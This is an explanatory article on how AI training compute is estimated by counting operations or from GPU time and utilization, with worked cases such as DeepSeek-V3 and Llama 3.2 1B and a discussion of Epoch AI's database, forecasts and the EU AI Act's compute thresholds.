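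An independent check needs a utilization rate from another source, either hardware counters, which Pedersen and colleagues used, or an assumption based on comparable runs. Hardware counters give a fairly coarse check, because for individual jobs their rate differed from the reported MFU by an average of roughly a quarter of a typical MFU.

Llama 3.1 405B passes the second kind of check. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that its training took 30.84 million H100-hours. The chips could have performed 1.1e26 FLOP in that time at their peak dense 16-bit rate. The usual utilization of 30–50% for a well-tuned model therefore gives 3.3e25 to 5.5e25 FLOP, a range that includes both of the JRC study's counts. The 6ND count implies a utilization of 35%.

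### An agreement: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens and 2.664 million H800-hours of pretraining. The calculation below uses the H100's peak speeds because the H800 has the same ones.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
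| Operation count | 6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 | 3.3e24 FLOP |
| Chip-time | 2.664e6 × 3,600 | 9.6e9 chip-seconds |
| Utilization against the BF16 peak | 3.3e24 / (9.6e9 × 989e12) | 35% |
| Utilization against the FP8 peak | 3.3e24 / (9.6e9 × 1,979e12) | 17% |

The correct peak is somewhere between the two, because DeepSeek ran most of the matrix multiplications in FP8 but kept attention, the output layer and a few other parts in higher precision. The utilization is therefore also between the two estimates. The operation count is probably a little low, because 6ND leaves out the core of the attention mechanism.

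Someone who didn't know the token count could still have made a good estimate. The utilization range for H800s is 0.15–0.35, and lowering it by a fifth for FP8 training gives 0.12–0.28. With the FP8 peak, the result is 2.3e24 to 5.3e24 FLOP. The geometric midpoint, 3.5e24, is 6% above the operation count, though a match this close is partly luck. The utilization range comes from Denain and Wu's assumption for Chinese models, and if they chose it with DeepSeek's figures in mind, the check is less independent.

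The chip-time may not be independent either. DeepSeek-AI also reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and multiplying this by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the published total of 2.664 million GPU-hours. The total may therefore be a typical rate multiplied by the token count, rather than a sum of logged hours. In that case it leaves out time lost to failures, and a wrong token count would change both estimates equally.

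*Rethinking LLM Advancement* mentions that some observers have doubted DeepSeek's training figures. The calculation shows that the reported hours are physically plausible for a model of this size and the reported number of tokens, but it can't show that the token count is correct.

### A failure: Model H

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain compute estimates for eight unnamed models. One of them, Model H, is a language model with one billion parameters, trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on 80 GB H100s. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission estimated that the training used 6.5e23 FLOP.

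Model H is almost certainly Llama 3.2 1B. The model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, lists the same number of hours on the same version of the chip. It also gives 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens, so the Commission could have counted the operations instead. Counting them as 6ND gives 6.6e22 FLOP, a tenth of the Commission's figure. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the 1e23 FLOP threshold that the Commission uses as a sign of a general-purpose model.

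If the operation count is right, utilization was only 5%, which is very low even for a small model. Rotaru's models of similar size reached about 50% on four H100s, although Meta may have spread the training over many more chips, leaving each with less work.

Llama 3.2 3B has 2.6 times as many parameters as the smaller model but took only 1.24 times as many hours, 460,000, which implies a utilization of 11%. If the hours consist of a fixed part and a part proportional to model size, the fixed part is about 314,000 hours, and the rest corresponds to an ordinary utilization of 33%. Two models are too few to confirm this split, but it suggests that most of the time went into something that didn't depend on model size.

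One candidate is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of larger ones. Meta used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as teachers for both models. But the card separately lists the time spent producing the teachers' outputs, 86,000 hours in total, so the 370,000 shouldn't include it.

Even so, 86,000 hours is too short for the larger teacher to have processed all 9 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that would take 1.26e24 FLOP, or at least 354,000 H100-hours at the 16-bit peak. Either Meta used the larger teacher on only part of the data, or the training hours include some of the teacher's work after all.

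Another possible explanation is the time spent loading the teachers' outputs and comparing them with the small model's, which depends little on the small model's size. Meta also mentions pruning, or cutting down a larger model, and any training before the cut would involve more than 1.23 billion parameters. The hours may also include later training phases, while the token count covers only pretraining.

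6.6e22 operations is the more believable figure for training the final model's 1.23 billion parameters, because nothing on the model card supports a utilization of 50%. If the teacher models' computation counts as training, the total is higher, but the card doesn't give enough information to calculate by how much.

The case also casts doubt on a rule of thumb suggested by Erben and colleagues in the JRC study, that a gap of more than ten times between the two estimates would be evidence that a developer had broken the reporting rules. The gap for Model H is just under ten times, using figures that Meta published openly, while a developer that reported only a fifth of its compute could stay well below that threshold. It is better to ask for an explanation when the gap reaches two or three times, without presuming that anyone has cheated.

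### How errors combine

When an estimator has to infer several inputs, the errors multiply. Suppose the number of chips is uncertain by a factor of 1.25, the training time by 1.35 and the utilization by 1.3. If all three are off by that much in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 1.25 × 1.35 × 1.3, or about 2.2.

Independent errors partly cancel, because one input may be too high while another is too low. The estimator can then add the squares of the logarithms:

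**combined factor = exp(√(ln²1.25 + ln²1.35 + ln²1.3)) ≈ 1.6**

With a combined factor of 1.58, an estimate of 1e25 FLOP would have a range of about 6.3e24 to 1.6e25. The three factors must have the same confidence level, such as 90%, and the combined factor then has roughly that level too. Better information about one input often helps less than expected. For example, learning the exact number of chips would reduce the combined factor only to 1.49.

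The inputs are often not independent, though. If an estimator infers both the number of chips and the training time from the same news report, a mistake in the report can distort both. With those two errors fully correlated and utilization independent, the combined factor is 1.8. A developer can remove both uncertainties by publishing its total chip-time, even if the number of chips remains unknown.

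Some errors affect many estimates at once. If every estimate in a dataset assumes 40% utilization and the true average is 30%, the estimates are a third too high on average, and adding more models doesn't reduce the error. Ratios between estimates are much less affected because the shared error cancels. But if utilization changes over time, for example because newer chips are harder to keep busy, comparisons between older and newer models are still biased.

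Uncertainty about the number format needs different treatment because only a few formats are possible. Averaging the V100's 16-bit and 32-bit peaks, for example, gives a figure that is wrong for both formats. It is clearer to give a separate estimate and range for each format and say which is more likely. The same applies when it is unclear whether a published peak assumes sparsity.

### Which method to prefer

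OpenAI preferred counting operations in 2018. Epoch AI recommended it in 2022 because utilization is hard to estimate, and advised using both methods where possible to check the result. Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu (*Please Report Your Compute*, 2023) also considered counting more accurate in general, but noted that hardware data can be easier to use for complex architectures. They urged researchers to publish a total in FLOP and didn't accept training time and hardware as a substitute.

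The JRC study instead recommends hardware records as the main method for regulators, even though two of its four authors, Heim and Sevilla, also worked on Epoch AI's 2022 report. The two recommendations can be reconciled because they are for different people. An outsider has to guess the utilization, while a developer can measure it and show the records to a regulator. Still, some of the arguments for hardware records are stronger than others.

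Erben and colleagues argue that developers guard their architecture and dataset size more closely than their hardware use, and that cloud companies could help confirm the hardware figures. This is true of chip-hours, but if the utilization rate is an MFU, a regulator can't verify it without the details the developer wants to keep secret. Hardware counters would avoid this problem, but they also count recomputed operations, which the Commission's guidelines exclude. Subtracting those operations could reduce the total by as much as a quarter.

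Unusual training methods provide a stronger argument for the GPU-time method. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself and searched through many possible continuations before each move. According to Erben and colleagues, the search took about 5.4e13 FLOP per move, 540 times the 1e11 FLOP used to train the network on that move. Counting only the training steps would miss more than 99% of the compute. Chip-hours include the search, but an operation count can include it only if the developer reveals how much searching the program did.

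The drawback is that chip-hours also include everything else run on the chips. If a rule exempts some of that work, such as safety tests, the developer can't easily use hardware records to separate it from training on the same chips. The developer would have to run the exempt work on different chips or count its operations and subtract them.

Hardware records are also better for estimating reinforcement learning compute, but only when the number of tokens is secret. Generating answers during this phase takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and outsiders rarely know the number of tokens. GPU-hours would include this work, but utilization could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.20, so the highest estimate is 20 times the lowest. A developer that knows its token counts can get a much more accurate estimate by counting operations.

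The JRC study includes the example of Tülu 405B, a model whose details the Allen Institute for AI published. In one late training phase, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers totalling about 150 million tokens. Training took six operations per parameter per token, and running a reference copy of the model took another two. The total is 8 × 150e6 × 405e9, or about 5e20 FLOP, which is about 0.001% of the roughly 4e25 FLOP spent on the original model.

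A developer's hardware records leave out work done on another company's chips. In the Tülu example, a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers, and the Allen Institute's own GPU logs would not include that work. Counting operations is difficult here too, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size. But the customer knows how many tokens it sent and received, and can combine that with a plausible range for the number of active parameters to make a rough estimate.

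## How compute datasets, forecasts and regulators use it

### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,700 models. If a developer has published a model's total training compute, Epoch AI enters that figure. Otherwise, its staff count operations if they know enough about the model and its data, and use the GPU-time method if they don't.

When the hardware is also secret, analysts can infer compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit a curve to the scores of models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that matches the new model's score. Epoch AI tested this method by estimating the compute of known models as if it were unknown, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which score higher partly because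 they use more compute on each answer.

Few compute estimates for the largest models come from GPU time. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models that it believed had passed 1e25 FLOP. Eight of them have no estimate. The estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 and xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3 rest mainly on hardware and training time. Seven more come from counting operations, and most of the others come from benchmark scores or from what the developer said about cost.

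Each database entry has a label that stands for a 90% interval:

| Label | Interval | Range for an estimate of 1e25 FLOP | Typical GPU-time case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3 times | 3.3e24 to 3e25 | only the utilization is a guess |
| Likely | within 10 times | 1e24 to 1e26 | the number format is a guess too |
| Speculative | within about 31 times | 3.2e23 to 3.1e26 | chips and training time are guesses |

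The label describes the least certain of three figures: compute, number of parameters and dataset size. A model with well-documented compute can therefore still get a poor label.

The Confident label may overstate the accuracy of some GPU-time estimates. It is based on the assumption that language models run at 30% to 50% utilization, but Model H from the Commission's guidelines seems to have run at about 5%. Assuming 40% would make its compute estimate eight times too high. A 90% interval should miss the true value about one time in ten, but small models and reinforcement learning could make misses more frequent.

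### GPT-4 and the largest known run

Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute at 2.1e25 FLOP, based on secondhand reports about its hardware and training time. OpenAI would have needed about 22,000 A100s to reach that total in 90 days at 40% utilization.

The database's documentation gives GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate. Taken literally, the label means the true figure could be anywhere from 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. The upper end exceeds the compute of any training run Epoch AI knew of three years after GPT-4's release, so the label is better read as a rough category than as a calculated interval. Multiplying plausible ranges for the chips, time and utilization would give a much narrower range.

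In September 2026, Epoch AI named xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for the previous model, Grok-3, is 4.6e26 FLOP, based on training time, available hardware and public statements by xAI and Musk. That corresponds to 13.5 million H100-days at 40% utilization, or 100,000 H100s for about 135 days.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and its record for estimated training compute should have been broken by now if training compute grows fivefold each year. Developers have probably trained larger models since then without publishing enough information for an estimate.

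Different methods can give very different estimates at this scale. The OpenAI run in Goodyear, Arizona, that Epoch AI studied with satellite images was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, these ranges give 1.2e26 to 5.6e26 FLOP. The list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives 6.4e25 for GPT-4.5, a figure inferred from benchmark scores. Even with the smallest cluster and shortest run, utilization would have to be 21% to match that figure. The hardware estimate seems more believable because benchmark scores also depend on how a developer trains a model. However, OpenAI may not have used the whole cluster for the whole period.

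### Growth rates

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs of any kind was doubling every 3.4 months, which is equivalent to growth of about 11.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives growth of 5 times a year since 2020 for frontier language models, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The two figures cover different periods and different sets of models.

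A wrong utilization rate affects a growth rate only if the error changes over time:

**estimated compute = true compute × (assumed utilization / true utilization)**

A constant error cancels out in the ratio of two estimates, so the growth rate stays correct.

Suppose instead that the assumed rate stays constant while true utilization halves over five years. The estimates then overstate annual growth by a factor of 2^(1/5), or about 1.15. If measured growth were 5 times a year, true growth would be about 4.4 times a year, with a doubling time of 5.7 months. After five years, the total increase would be about 1,560-fold rather than 3,125-fold.

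Even with this large drift, the growth rate stays within Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year. True utilization would have to fall by two thirds in five years to bring the rate down to 4 times a year. The effect on the real trend is even smaller, because many of the estimates come from operation counts, which don't depend on utilization.

A change in the mix of methods can cause the same problem. If all the early estimates came from operation counts, and all the estimates five years later came from GPU time and were a third too high, growth of 4.7 times a year would look like 5 times a year. This is a realistic concern because developers now publish less about their models than they used to.

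Analysts can also use the formula to separate the sources of growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. The remaining factor of 3.6 a year must come from more chips, faster chips and better utilization. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better hardware and algorithms. On current trends, training runs will reach that length around 2027. If nothing else changed, compute would then grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, though developers could make up the difference with more chips.

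### Forecasts

For a forecast, an error in utilization amounts to a shift in time:

**shift in years = ln(error factor) / ln(growth per year)**

In her 2020 draft on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra guessed two utilization rates, 10% and 25%, which differ by a factor of 2.5. If compute grows fivefold each year, choosing one rate instead of the other moves the date at which developers reach a given amount of compute by about seven months, which is small for a forecast that spans decades.

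The AI 2027 scenario, a detailed story about rapid AI progress, uses the GPU-time method for runs that hadn't happened yet. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, starts with the world's stock of AI chips, converted into the equivalent number of H100s. He multiplies it by the leading company's share and by the part of that share used for training. For a fictional model called Agent-1, which trains from July 2025 to February 2026, the calculation looks like this:

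| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips | 18 million H100-equivalents |
| Leading company's share | 9% |
| Part used for training | 40% |
| Chips used for training | 648,000 H100-equivalents |
| Compute in 243 days at 100% utilization | 1.3e28 FLOP |
| At 30% utilization | 4.0e27 FLOP |
| At 40% utilization | 5.4e27 FLOP |

Dean's own total is 4e27 FLOP. He assumes 40% utilization in his chart of compute growth but 30% in his table of how the company uses its compute, and the lower rate fits his totals better. He expects the leading company's compute to grow by a factor of 3.4 each year, so the difference between the two rates equals less than three months of growth.

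Dean's treatment of later runs is a bigger problem. He expects post-training, mostly reinforcement learning, to take up 90–95% of training compute in 2027. If that work runs at 10% utilization and the rest at 30%, the average is about 12%, and the run he puts at 1e28 FLOP for mid-2027 would be closer to 4e27. The number of chips and the company's spending would stay the same, so this matters only to someone who needs the total in FLOP.

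### From operations to dollars

The formula can also run backwards, from an operation count to chip-hours and then to a cost:

**cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour**

Utilization is now in the denominator, so a lower rate gives a higher result. Denain and Wu used this equation to estimate how much of a company's research and development (R&D) compute goes into the final training runs of the models it releases. For ordinary training, they assumed utilization of 0.15 to 0.35 and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At the middle of both ranges, a run of 1e24 FLOP takes 1.2 million GPU-hours and costs $2.6 million. Across the full ranges, the cost varies from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

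To combine these uncertainties, Denain and Wu ran a simulation with 50,000 draws. Each draw used the same price for all models and the same utilization rate for all training of a given type. They reasoned that both depend mainly on the market and the period. This is cautious because separate draws for each model would let the errors partly cancel and make the total look more certain.

They compared the results with what three companies spent on R&D compute:

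| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong. OpenAI's total comes from press reports about documents for investors. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is 12.2%.

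The finding that final runs are a minority of spending looks solid, but the exact shares don't. One weakness is that most of the FLOP figures come from Epoch AI's database, which normally assumes 30–50% utilization. If a figure was calculated from GPU-hours at 40% utilization, converting it back at 23% gives 1.7 times the original hours. The conversion should use the same rate as the original estimate, or avoid FLOP altogether. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI avoided FLOP by multiplying chips by hours and price, so utilization didn't affect the result.

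### The EU's thresholds

The EU's AI Act ties some obligations to training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate it. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The EU's AI rules set two thresholds for training compute. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 1e23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

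Developers may count operations or use what the European Commission calls the hardware-based approach:

**C = N · L · H · U**

This is the GPU-time formula, with U for utilization. All operations count equally, whatever the number format, and recomputation to save memory doesn't count, so U has to be an MFU. The guidelines call it "GPU utilisation", a term monitoring tools also use for a quite different figure.

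An estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, in the developer's best judgement. A guess of 40% utilization meets this standard if the true rate is between 28% and 52% and the other inputs are exact. That range includes most well-tuned runs on H100s but not Beam, which ran at about 20%. Using HFU by mistake overestimates compute by at most a third of the true value, or 25% of the reported figure, which is within the margin if nothing else is wrong.

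The assumed utilization can also determine whether a model falls above or below a threshold. The Commission's Model B, an image generator, took 200,000 A100-hours to train. The Commission assumes 50% utilization and a peak of 300e12 FLOP/s, which gives 1.08e23 FLOP. At 40% utilization, the estimate would be 8.6e22 FLOP, below the threshold that this example helped to justify.

An H100 at 40% utilization performs 989e12 × 0.4 × 86,400, or 3.4e19, operations per day, so reaching the threshold of 1e25 FLOP takes about 293,000 H100-days. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $14 million. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take 29 days, and the largest data centre Epoch AI knows of, with a capacity of 1.5 million H100s, would take less than five hours.

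The threshold has nevertheless not changed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still sets the threshold at 1e25 FLOP. The article also allows the Commission to change the number through a delegated act, without new legislation.

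The EU has begun enforcing these rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. More models will fall under the rules every year. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, by the start of 2027.

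### What should count

The accuracy of an estimate matters less if people disagree about what it should include. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include major AI developers, sets out its position in *Measuring Training Compute*. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for a much broader count in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*.

| Compute used for | Frontier Model Forum | EU guidelines, 1e25 threshold | Casper and colleagues |
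|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation to save memory | excluded | excluded | included |
| Discarded versions and failed experiments | excluded | excluded | included |
| Generating private synthetic data | no specific rule | included, even for discarded samples | included |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | no specific rule | excluded | included |
| Safety tests | no specific rule | excluded | excluded if they only reduce risk |

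Casper and colleagues worry that developers will arrange their work to keep the official compute total low. Their main example is distillation, where a developer could use most of its compute to train a large teacher model, then report only the smaller amount used to train a student model that learned from it. Casper and colleagues supported the Commission's draft guidelines because these counted teacher models, but the final version leaves out the compute used to train them.

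Leaving out the teacher's training can greatly lower a student model's total. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters took 5e25 FLOP to train and generates 10 trillion tokens for a student with 8 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 400e9 × 10e12, or 8e24 FLOP, and training the student takes 4.8e23. The EU total for the student is 8.5e24, just under the threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise it to 5.8e25. The EU rules would still cover the teacher if the developer released it in Europe, but not necessarily if it stayed in-house.

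Discarded work adds much more to a compute count than recomputation, which adds at most a third and doesn't make the model more capable. If final runs are only 10–23% of R&D compute spending, counting everything could give a total four to ten times that of the final runs alone, although a company would have to decide how to divide shared research among its models.

The broad count suits the GPU-time method better because a developer can add up all of a project's chip-hours and multiply by HFU, without separating anything out.

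The Frontier Model Forum considers operation counting more precise but accepts the hardware method for a first assessment. It describes that method as multiplying chip-days by peak speed, without adjusting for utilization. This makes the result far too high as an estimate but useful as an upper limit. A 16-bit run that used fewer than 117,000 H100-days can't have reached 1e25 FLOP, even at 100% utilization. For an FP8 run, the corresponding figure is about 58,500 H100-days.

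### Compute as a measure of capability

Regulators use training compute because it has roughly tracked what models can do. In an essay with Google DeepMind policy staff, Epoch AI argues that this link is getting weaker. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a better model. Reasoning training now improves models far more per operation than pretraining does. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, scored 48%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so it would fall within the EU's 30% error margin.

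The essay also mentions compute that many totals leave out, such as the compute used to train teacher models and the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Tools like web search and coding environments can make a finished model more capable without further training. Google has an interest in how governments regulate models, but readers don't have to trust the company to accept these examples.

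Epoch AI's totals include pretraining and post-training compute but leave out the generation of synthetic data, which the EU counts toward its legal threshold of 1e25 FLOP. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating that data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. A model that Epoch lists just below 1e25 FLOP may therefore be above the EU's threshold.

Epoch AI and its co-authors suggest keeping compute thresholds and using them to choose which models to test directly. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and the most capable models will probably still be those trained with the most compute.
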